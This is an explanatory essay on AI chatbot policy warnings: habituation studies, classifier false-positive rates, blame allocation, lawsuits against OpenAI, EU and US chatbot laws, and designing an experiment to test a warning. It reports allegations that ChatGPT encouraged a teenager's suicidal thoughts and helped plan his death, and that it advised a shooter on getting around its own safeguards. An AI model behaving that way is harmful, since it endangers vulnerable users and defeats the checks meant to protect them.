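People don't normally see 160 warnings in half an hour, so the researchers also ran a three-week experiment on students' own phones. They asked the students to download and review three apps each weekday from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a box listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had been told to reject any app that asked for one of four alarming permissions, such as charging their credit card or selling their browsing data. They had also passed a quiz on those four permissions.

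The 102 students who took part for long enough saw about five warning boxes a day. At the start, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those whose box always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose box kept changing rejected 76%.

Students who ignored the warning suffered no harm, so they may have stopped believing it. Vance and colleagues point out that this was equally true of both groups. If disbelief reduced obedience by the same amount in each, it explains at most the 11-point fall in the group whose warnings changed. That leaves about 21 points of the other group's fall to be explained by the warning's unchanging appearance. This is good evidence that habituation affects behaviour as well as eye movements. However, the study doesn't show that the benefit of changing a warning lasts for months, and the students had an unusual reason to hurry because they were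 paid to install apps.

Changing how a warning looks can make people notice it again but can't make them believe it. If a chatbot's warning is usually wrong, animating it will only draw more attention to its mistakes. Ahmia also rotated its messages, but it did so to compare them, so its results don't settle whether variety keeps people reading.

### Other notices wear out the warning too

People can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. For *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues asked 600 people to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a small box showed their score and they had to click "continue". A security warning replaced this box after the first picture for some people and after the fifteenth for others.

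People who had already dismissed 14 score boxes paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to obey it. The effect depended on how closely the warning resembled the score box. To check whether tiredness was the cause, the researchers showed some people a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and concluded that it was not.

A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports three more experiments, two of them in the field. In these experiments, a warning held attention better if it looked different from routine notifications or if people had to respond to it differently. Chat products also show notices about usage limits, new features and paid plans. A policy warning in the same style of box could have lost much of its effect before a user first sees it.

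False alarms from one type of warning can also make people distrust another. Felt and colleagues reserved the red background for malware and phishing warnings, because people who confused these accurate warnings with certificate warnings might stop trusting them. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's notices about extra safety checks should look nothing like its warnings about abuse material.

### How precise a warning has to be

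Precision can be low even with a good classifier, because permitted messages far outnumber forbidden ones. The next table shows how precision changes with the false positive rate, the share of permitted messages that the classifier wrongly flags. It assumes a million messages, of which 1,000 break a rule, and a classifier that catches 900 of those. In the first row, 900 of the 10,890 warnings are correct. The last column is for someone who sends 30 permitted messages a day.

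| False positive rate | Wrong warnings per million messages | Precision | Wrong warnings for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 8% | 2 a week |
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% | 1 a month |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% | 1 a year |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99% | 1 a decade |

For half of its flags to be correct, the classifier can wrongly flag at most about one in 1,100 permitted messages. For nine in ten to be correct, the limit is one in 10,000.

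No browser study varied a warning's accuracy while keeping its design the same, so none shows where between 8% and 99% users stop believing it. There may be no sharp threshold, since Chrome's redesign led more users to obey the warning without making it more accurate. But chat users will probably be less forgiving of false alarms than browser users. Someone who clicks through a certificate warning rarely learns whether it was a false alarm, whereas someone who gets a policy warning after asking about a rash knows at once that it was.

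The accuracy of warnings also varies widely between users. With the classifier in the first row, a person who sends 100 messages, 20 of which break a rule, gets about 18 deserved warnings and one mistaken one, so the warnings look reliable to them. For a person who never breaks a rule, every warning is a mistake, however good the classifier is. Low overall precision may therefore weaken deterrence among persistent offenders less than the 8% suggests. It mainly reduces trust in the company among people who did nothing wrong, and it weakens the warning's effect on people who break a rule only occasionally and have already seen several false alarms.

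Precision also depends on whose messages the company scans. If one message in 20 broke a rule, the same classifier would have a precision of 83%. That is a reason to apply sensitive filters only to accounts with confirmed violations, as Anthropic does with people who repeatedly break its policy. The violations need to be confirmed because an account with many flags may belong to someone who writes about a sensitive subject.

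### Fewer warnings or wider coverage

A company can usually reduce false positives only by requiring a higher score before it warns anyone, and then it misses more violations. Suppose raising the required score lowers the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% but catches only 600 violations instead of 900. The share of warnings that are correct rises from 8% to 86%, but 300 more violations get no warning.

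Missing those 300 requests could be serious if the warning is the only safeguard. But a chat product can also refuse to answer, and a mistaken refusal is less insulting than a mistaken accusation. The company could refuse at a low threshold of suspicion, with a neutral explanation, and send a policy warning only at a high one. Browsers, by contrast, block a page outright when an attack is certain and let people click through when it is not, because blocking every doubtful page would make much of the web unusable.

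Google's Chrome browser now asks permission before it opens a public site over an unencrypted connection. Thompson, Acer and colleagues explain in *HTTPS by default* (2025) that warning about every unencrypted connection would have interrupted about one page visit in 50. To limit these interruptions, Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for sites that a person visits regularly, and it exempts private networks, where attacks are harder. The Chrome team also asked the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic to fix their sites first.

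In a trial of Chrome's warnings before insecure HTTP connections, the typical user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Google turned the warnings on for everyone in October 2026, according to *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026). The trial figures cover how many warnings people saw, not how many they obeyed, so the click-through rates from 2013 and 2015 are still more informative about behaviour, although both browsers have since changed their warnings.

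A chat company could borrow the idea by warning once per conversation while its classifier keeps scoring every message. A novelist working on a murder scene would see one warning instead of 15. Someone with bad intentions would also see fewer warnings, but the model would still refuse their harmful requests.

### Who receives the false alarms

In the table, every permitted message is equally likely to be wrongly flagged, but classifiers make most of their mistakes on permitted messages that resemble forbidden ones. Suppose that 20,000 of the 999,000 permitted messages are about illness, abuse or violent fiction, and that they receive half of the 9,990 wrong flags. One in four of those messages would trigger a warning, compared with about one in 200 of the rest, although the overall false positive rate would still be 1%.

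The ChatGPT user whose descriptions of symptoms kept triggering the orange boxes may have been in this position. Most of the ways such users can respond are bad for them. They can use vaguer words and get a worse answer about their medication. They can stop asking, which matters most for someone who has told nobody else about the abuse. Or they can learn to dismiss the boxes without reading them, and then miss a warning about their account.

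Penalties based on a count of warnings make this worse. If one in four questions is flagged, a nurse who asks 20 such questions in a week gets five warnings. Under a rule that suspends accounts after three, she would lose access by about Wednesday, while someone who sends a single request for malware would keep their account. Before a company penalizes users for accumulated warnings, it should have a person check those warnings. It should also measure false positives separately for health, abuse and fiction, because an average over all messages hides the higher rates among the people who are flagged most.

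## Who is held responsible once a warning has been shown

A user with a record of warnings can lose their account. If someone later gets hurt, that record can also affect whom people blame. No published experiment appears to have tested this effect on blame with a chat product's policy warnings, so the evidence comes from older studies of household products and from lawsuits against OpenAI that are at an early stage.

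### How people divide the blame

Laughery and colleagues (1998), in *Effects of Warnings on Responsibility Allocation*, gave students short accounts of accidents and asked them to divide responsibility among the product's maker, the shop that sold it and the user. In one account, a woman takes ibuprofen for toothache late in pregnancy and her baby suffers brain damage. Some students read that the label carried a warning against taking the drug in the last three months of pregnancy, while others read nothing about a label.

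| Experiment | Warning | User's share | Maker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (29 students) | None | 68% | 31% |
| | Present | 94% | 4% |
| 2 (71 students) | None | 41% | 50% |
| | Vague | 76% | 20% |
| | Clear | 79% | 15% |
| 3 (38 students) | Vague | 69% | 25% |
| | Clear | 83% | 11% |
| 4 (88 students) | None | 41% | 49% |
| | Present | 85% | 11% |

A warning shifted 26 to 44 percentage points of the blame to the user. In the second experiment, the clear warnings had colour, pictures and an explicit description of the danger. The vague ones were plain paragraphs that left much of this out, yet they reduced the maker's blame almost as much. Each student saw only one kind and may have noted only that there was a warning. In the third experiment, students saw both versions after every accident, and the vague warning left the maker with more than twice as much blame as the clear one. Laughery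 and colleagues acknowledge that students who saw both versions may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

A company that cared only about avoiding blame would have little reason to write a good warning if nobody compared its warning with a better one. In a lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers can make that comparison for the jury.

Warnings shifted less blame to users when the danger was obvious. Students gave the user of an axe 93% of the blame without a warning and 98% with one, but for ibuprofen the user's share rose from 51% to 91%. The danger of asking a chatbot for malware is also obvious, so most people will blame the user whether or not a warning appeared. A warning could matter more for a danger that is hard to see, such as the risk that months of conversation with an agreeable chatbot will reinforce a delusion.

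The severity of the injury made little difference overall, but when there was a warning, students assigned the maker somewhat more of the blame for severe injuries than for mild ones. Laughery and colleagues suggest that people may expect a company to do more than warn when the harm could be serious. Griffin and Babin (1992), in *Consumer Assessments of Responsibility for Product-Related Injuries*, found that regulations, promotional policies and how unexpected the injury was could also change whom people held responsible.

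These percentages may not carry over to chat products. The labels described a danger, whereas a policy warning usually tells users only that a message may break a rule. A chat company also scores the message, shows the warning and then decides whether to answer, while the maker of ibuprofen isn't there when somebody swallows the pill. People may be much less willing to excuse a company that warned a user and then answered anyway. Researchers could test this with four versions of one story, varying whether the product showed a warning and whether it answered.

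The participants were also students filling in questionnaires, not jurors who had listened to a grieving family for weeks. In March 2026, courts in New Mexico and California returned verdicts against prominent social media companies for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those cases weren't decided on whether a warning had appeared, but they suggest that jurors won't automatically blame the user of a digital product.

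### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, the pilots reacted wrongly, and much of the public blame fell on them. Elish noted that automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand.

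Awad and colleagues (2020) found in an experiment on partly automated cars that people blamed the driver more than the car when both made a mistake.

Elish was writing about operators, and the idea fits some chat users better than others. Someone who wants malware chooses the aim and may hide it from the company, so blaming them is hardly unfair. A teenager who confides in a chatbot for months is much closer to Elish's pilots. The teenager chooses what to type, but not how the company trained the model, what the model retains from earlier conversations, or whether it ever ends one. A warning can make such a user look more in control than they were, because they appear to have chosen to continue after seeing it.

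### What the law asks of a warning

In American law, someone injured by a product can sue over its warnings, its design, or both. The duty to warn requires a maker to tell users about dangers it knows or should know of, unless they are obvious. A notice that a request may violate the usage policies does little to meet this duty, because it describes the company's rules rather than the product's dangers. For example, OpenAI could repeatedly warn a user about breaking its rules without mentioning that long conversations might worsen a delusion.

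A design defect is a fault in how the maker planned the product. In California, where most of the ChatGPT cases are, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. A warning doesn't excuse a danger that a reasonable design would have removed. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts consult, favors a safer design over a warning when the maker could reasonably have adopted one and the warning would leave a significant risk. For example, a saw maker can't leave off a cheap guard that would keep fingers away from the blade and print a warning on the handle instead.

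A user's own carelessness can still reduce what the maker pays, because California juries divide fault in percentages. If a jury set damages at $1 million and divided fault as the students did in the second experiment, the maker would pay $500,000 without a warning and $200,000 with a vague one. So even a vague warning could save a company a lot of money if it loses in court.

Someone who sues over a missing warning also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese engineer suing OpenAI over the suicide of his 15-year-old son, believes the boy would have stayed away from ChatGPT if he had known about the danger (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, The San Francisco Focal, 2026). Research showing that people often ignore warnings could help OpenAI against such a claim, because it suggests that a warning might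 have changed nothing. The same research would weaken the company's defense against a claim about the product's design, because it suggests that a warning is a poor substitute for a safer product.

Much of this depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside those rules. If the courts agree, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

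### Fair notice or a cheap substitute

OpenAI calls responsible use "a shared priority" in its current usage policies, effective from 20 November 2026. It says that it holds people accountable "for inappropriate use of our services" and that anyone who breaks its rules or gets around its safeguards may lose access. OpenAI also describes its own part, which includes monitoring use and publishing what its systems can and can't do. But the policies set out penalties only for users, with none for OpenAI if its safeguards fail.

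The best argument for relying on rules and warnings is that they give adults fair notice. Users know why they are asking, while the company has to guess from a few lines of text. If the company tried to make every harmful use impossible, it would also have to turn away nurses, novelists and security engineers who ask similar questions. A person who has read a clear rule, receives a warning and carries on has made a choice, and it seems wrong to make everyone else bear the consequences.

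Critics can reply that a warning is a cheap substitute for a safer design. It may shift much of the blame to users, so the company has less reason to spend money on improving the model, which only the company can change. The people most likely to come to harm, such as children and people in a mental health crisis, are also often the least able to act on a warning.

OpenAI's October 2025 rewording of its policies on legal and medical advice gives the critics some support. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) interprets the change as an effort to protect the company from liability. ChatGPT still drafted contracts for people who asked, so the new wording changed the company's legal position more than it changed the product.

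Neither argument holds in every case. The argument from fair notice is strongest when a user hides a plan to hurt someone else and the model has already refused to help. It is weakest when the user is a child, when the model's replies add to the danger, or when the company had a safer version and chose not to use it. Adam Raine's parents allege that all three of these conditions were present in his case.

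### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT validated and encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing them. Their claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the parents rely on the ordinary consumer test, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than a customer would expect.

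Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the Raines also allege OpenAI had technology to cut off certain requests and used it against people seeking copyrighted material, but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the company would find it hard to argue that a safer design was impractical.

In October 2025, the Raines added a claim that OpenAI had loosened ChatGPT's safeguards in the months before the death (Jungco, 2025, *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death*). Under OpenAI's 2022 guidelines, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. The family says that later changes kept the model in the conversation, offering comfort. They now accuse the company of "intentional misconduct", a more serious charge than their earlier one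 of "reckless indifference".

The amendment matters for the law on warnings because the alternative design would be one OpenAI had already used. In experiments with accident stories, people also blame a maker more when they learn it neglected safety. But OpenAI could argue that the older design was not clearly safer, since a chatbot that abruptly stops talking to a suicidal person may also do harm. A court would need evidence from clinicians to settle whether the older design was safer.

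In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that it was "not caused by ChatGPT" and that Raine had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Futurism quotes the most criticized passage, in which OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. The company pointed out that its terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

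Defendants usually plead every defence they might need, because they can lose the ones they leave out, so that list may not be OpenAI's considered view of what happened. OpenAI also qualified the passage with "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed". The most important word in the passage is "unforeseeable", because a maker generally remains responsible for misuse it could have foreseen. A company that bans a use by name, and trains its model to respond to it, has plainly foreseen that use in general terms.

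Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the Raine family, said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", including Adam Raine, PC Gamer reported. Eli Wade-Scott, another of the family's lawyers, told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability.

The 100 referrals are the closest thing in the case to warnings, although they offered help and did not accuse Raine of breaking a rule. OpenAI can cite them as evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to talk to someone who could help, while the family can use them to suggest that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and still carried on the conversation. Research on browser warnings gives reason to doubt that the hundredth referral had nearly as much effect as the first. A jury would need to see what ChatGPT wrote just before and after each one. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says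 that the family quoted the chats selectively, and notes that OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal.

No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2026, a judge combined the case with 11 others and paused them all until a new judge could take over. The Raines had opposed this and OpenAI had supported it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The plaintiffs who asked for the cases to be combined allege both that OpenAI failed to warn consumers of ChatGPT's risks and that it designed the product badly, with features such as memory and a tendency to flatter that made users dependent on it.

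By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could last years. Swift (2026) reported the hearing in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. On 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still unresolved. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment until the facts come out in court.

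Two related lawsuits show a limit to how far warnings can protect a company from blame. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state lawsuit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal one concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case, a procedural ruling that did not decide fault (Daily Journal, 2026). OpenAI can argue that Soelberg ignored warnings or broke its terms, if the evidence supports that, but it can't argue the same about his mother, because she wasn't the one using the chatbot.

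### When a ban shows what the company knew

Warnings and bans can also move blame towards the company, because they show that it had noticed a possible problem. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said its automated system detected the account in June 2025 and human reviewers then considered referring it to the police. They closed the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral. The ban did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT, because she had a second account. OpenAI found that account only after police released her name, according to The Canadian Press (2026).

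Edelson PC, which represents the victims' families and also the Raines, gives a different version of events. It alleges that about 12 employees saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm", that OpenAI's leaders overruled them, and that OpenAI did nothing about the second account. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and the firm notes that Altman apologised publicly in the week before the families sued. No court has settled whether employees recognised an imminent danger.

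A ban after human review is much stronger evidence of what a company knew than an automatic warning, which may appear without any employee having read the conversation. But a company can know that an account broke its rules on violence without knowing that the owner would kill people. American law also doesn't generally require anyone to protect strangers from another person's crime. One exception comes from the Tarasoff case of 1976, in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. It is unclear whether judges will extend a similar duty to a company whose software processes millions of conversations.

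After the shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account now, and that it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police forces, The Logic reported. It also promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban, and in July it said it would notify parents whose teenagers break its rules on violence (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). These changes don't prove that the earlier decision was negligent, and American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements as proof of negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make them.

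In September OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking an American court to dismiss lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia's premier blamed 30 new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then filed its own suit in California, saying that the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

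By 5 December, a California judge had ordered the conversations made public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). They should help show what the reviewers could have seen. They may also bear on ChatGPT's design, because Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* cites a report in Mother Jones that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on how to get around its own safeguards. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI would find it much harder to blame the user alone for the workaround.

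A court can also decide, instead of the company, whether a suspended user is let back in. In April 2026, after a woman said her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats against her, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended for several weeks (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

A company might monitor chats less closely if every flag could become evidence against it. The law partly guards against this, because negligence covers what a company should have known as well as what it did know. A company that fears liability might also report too many people. OpenAI says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Suppose that 90 of them are planning an attack, and that the company reports 72 of those to the police, along with one in 100,000 of everyone else. The police would receive about 9,000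 mistaken reports, and fewer than one report in 100 would be correct. Those wrongly reported would include crime writers and teenagers making tasteless jokes, and a police visit would be far worse for them than an orange warning box.

Canada has discussed having its own experts assess flagged conversations before anyone decides whether to call the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, argues that restricting access to chatbots would still leave companies without a rule on what to do when their systems detect alarming behaviour. Until there is such a rule, each company sets its own threshold for acting, and the courts will judge that threshold only after someone has been hurt.

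## Deciding whether to show, change or remove a warning

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot in Europe and the United States. When its classifier flags a request as a possible attempt to get malware, the model refuses, and the company adds an orange box saying that the request may violate its rules. Of the users who see the box, 36% make another such request within 30 days. The company doesn't know what that figure would be without the box, and it has to decide whether to keep, rewrite or remove it.

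### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act sets different duties for different kinds of online service. *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (EU Monitor, 2022) defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by users, at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also spreads this information to the public, as Facebook does.

A hosting service that removes a user's content or suspends their account for breaking its rules must give that user a clear and specific statement of reasons, covering the facts, the rule, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. The duty also covers suspending the service "in whole or in part", but not sending a warning. So even if the chatbot counts as a hosting service, the company could show or remove its orange warning box without giving reasons. It would probably have to give reasons for a 24-hour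 pause like the one ChatGPT now imposes on people looking for CSAM.

Online platforms, except most small companies, have further duties. They must let people complain for free for at least six months after a decision, and can't leave the outcome to software alone. They must also suspend people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, but only after warning them. Before suspending someone, the platform must consider the number of illegal items, their share of the person's activity, their seriousness and, where possible, the person's intent, most of which a rule of three flags and a suspension would ignore.

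It is unclear how much of this applies to chatbots. Ordinary chat doesn't seem to be an online platform, because private conversations don't reach the public, although a feature for publishing conversations might be one. A chatbot stores what people type, as a hosting service would, but it also writes much of the conversation, and the definition of hosting covers only information provided by users.

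On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks such as harm to minors and to users' mental well-being. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because people can chat with it without searching the web, and the status of the chat function remains open. Being a search engine doesn't make ChatGPT an online platform, so the designation doesn't by itself require OpenAI to warn users before suspending them.

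OpenAI already follows some of the platform rules. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT's chat interface as well as its search function, and says that users can challenge certain decisions through the complaints system that the Act requires platforms to have. Courts don't have to adopt this one company's practice.

The Act also requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life. CIPPIC finds that Canada lacks a rule of this kind.

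### Reminders that the user is talking to an AI

Other laws require notices that don't accuse the user of anything. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) explains. Several American states go further for companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user.

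California's SB 243 requires a notice whenever a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). An earlier version of the bill would have required reminders for every user, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York does require them for everyone (New York State Senate, *Section 1702 Notifications*, 2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* compares California's law with newer ones in Oregon and Washington.

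| State | In force from | Who gets timed reminders | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 2025 | All users | At the start (at most once a day), then every 3 hours |
| California | January 2026 | Known minors | Every 3 hours |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Known or likely minors | Every 3 hours |
| Washington | January 2027 | All users | At the start, then every 3 hours (every hour for minors) |

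These laws may cover general-purpose chatbots too. California's definition depends on what a system can do, so a chatbot that can meet someone's social needs may qualify even if most people use it for homework. New York excludes systems used primarily for research or technical assistance, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. The company with the orange box could therefore have to give reminders in California but not in New York.

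New York legislator Alex Bores defended the reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He argued that people who know they are talking to software still start to treat it as human, and that an interruption curbs their growing attachment. Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo are more doubtful. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that reminders are unlikely to do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation, and could add to the distress of those who are already isolated. They accept that a carefully worded and timed reminder may help in some contexts. According to Michigan State University (2026), they want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

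A legislator's argument and an opinion paper can't settle this, and research on other warnings is only loosely relevant. People pay less attention to a security warning each time it appears, so someone who chats every day would probably soon stop reading the reminder. Trigger warnings made people more anxious beforehand and no less distressed afterwards, so a well-meant notice can have drawbacks. But Bores's argument depends on the interruption, while the researchers' main objection is that the reminder gives users no new information. An experiment could separate the effect of the interruption from that of the message by giving some people the reminder and others a pause of the same length that doesn't mention AI.

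The three-hour interval also means that a teenager who chats for two hours every evening would never see California's timed reminder, however attached to the chatbot they became. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether a short break restarts the three hours.

From January 2027, researchers could compare minors in Washington, who will get hourly reminders, with minors in California. But Washington's law will also restrict excessive praise and messages that discourage breaks, so a difference-in-differences study would measure the effect of the whole law, not just the reminders.

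California and New York also require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, companies must tell California how many referrals they issued in the previous year. That number could rise because more users are in distress, the classifier has become more sensitive, or the product has grown. It also won't show whether anyone called. Another California law, signed in September 2026, will limit minors' time with chatbots and require companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

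None of these laws decides what should happen to an orange box about malware.

### Choosing a message

The company could show no message and only score requests in the background. This suits borderline requests that the model can safely answer, because the company doesn't wrongly accuse anyone and people testing different wordings can't tell which ones it flags. But users don't learn the rules this way, and those who later lose their accounts could fairly complain that nobody told them.

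When a request is too risky to answer but the user may be honest, a refusal with a reason is better. A security engineer who learns that the model will explain a flaw but won't write a working attack can ask for the explanation. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, giving reasons made refusals less unsatisfying as long as refusals were rare.

A warning that names the specific rule is most useful to people who don't know that rule, such as someone who sees nothing wrong with trying an old password on a former employer's system. It is less useful to someone who wants ransomware and already knows this is forbidden, and it may help them disguise the request.

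A help link makes sense only where a suitable support service exists, so it doesn't suit the malware warning. For suicidal thoughts, the state laws require companies that run companion chatbots to provide a link, so these companies can decide only how to present it.

The harshest option is a warning with a consequence, such as a pause or the loss of the account, for people who continue after a confirmed violation. In its European transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described a system that tracks each account's violations and automatically sends messages about possible termination. The stated purpose was "notice and education" and timely action against repeat violators. OpenAI said human reviewers had typically confirmed the violations that could lead to termination, which reduces the risk that someone loses an account because of repeated false positives.

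The most useful test of the malware box is to compare a refusal that gives a reason with the same refusal plus a specific warning. If the warning has no additional effect, the company can remove it without making the model more permissive.

### Setting up the test

The company randomly assigns every account to one of two groups and follows each account that triggers the classifier from its first flag during the test. Both groups get the same model and the same refusal with a reason, but the holdout group doesn't get the warning. Long-standing users may have learned to ignore the old warning, so the company should also report results for new accounts alone.

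| Outcome | What the company counts |
|---|---|
| Repeat attempts | Users who make the same kind of request again within 7 days, and within 30 days |
| Rewording | Users who ask for the same thing in different words |
| Help clicks | Users who open a support link, if the message has one |
| Departures | Users who send nothing at all in the 30 days after the flag |
| Successful appeals | Warned users who appeal and turn out to have broken no rule |

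Measuring repeat attempts after both seven and 30 days shows whether an effect lasts. If the warned group makes fewer repeat attempts after seven days but not after 30, the warning may only have delayed people. Human reviewers who don't know which group a user is in should check a random sample of later conversations to catch attempts that the classifier misses and to tell innocent rewording from disguise.

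People who leave can't make another attempt, so a warning that drives users away will seem to reduce repeat attempts. The company should therefore publish departures and repeat attempts together, each as a share of everyone it flagged, including those who left.

The company can't compare appeals between the two groups, because users in the holdout see no warning to appeal. Reviewers can instead check a random sample of first flags from both groups and identify the users who broke no rule. If the warned users among them leave more often or ask fewer permitted questions than the unwarned ones, the company has measured a harm that appeals would mostly miss.

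The company also has to name its main outcome, here repeat attempts within 30 days, before the test starts. If it tested five independent outcomes at the 5% level and the warning affected none of them, it would still have about a 23% chance of finding at least one "significant" result.

### How many users the test needs

Suppose the company wants to be able to detect a fall in repeat attempts from 40% in the holdout to 36% in the warned group. The number of flagged users it needs in each group is approximately:

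n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share who try again without the warning and p₂ is the share who try again with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level, so that a useless warning would appear to have an effect only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, so that the test would detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time. With these figures:

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2304) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 2,300

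The test therefore needs about 4,600 flagged users in total. If the company flags 500 new users a week, enrolment takes a little over nine weeks, and the last users need another 30 days of follow-up.

The sample-size formula squares the difference, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed. Detecting a fall from 40% to 38% takes about 9,300 users in each group. False positives make a warning harder to believe, and they can also make it harder to test by shrinking the measured effect. Suppose half of the flagged users broke no rule, and the classifier flags 40% of them again whether or not they see a warning. If the warning lowers repeat attempts among the real offenders from 40% to 36%, the overall rate falls only to 38%.

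The groups can differ in size. If the company wants to withhold the warning from only one flagged user in ten, it needs about 1,300 people in the holdout and 11,700 in the warned group. Fewer people go without the warning than with an even split, but the test takes nearly three times as long.

### Using the result

Suppose the test ends with 40% of the holdout and 39% of the warned group trying again. With 2,300 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about 2.8 percentage points, so the warning could have reduced repeat attempts by as much as 3.8 points or increased them by as much as 1.8. The company shouldn't announce that warnings don't work, because the reduction could be nearly as large as the one it was looking for.

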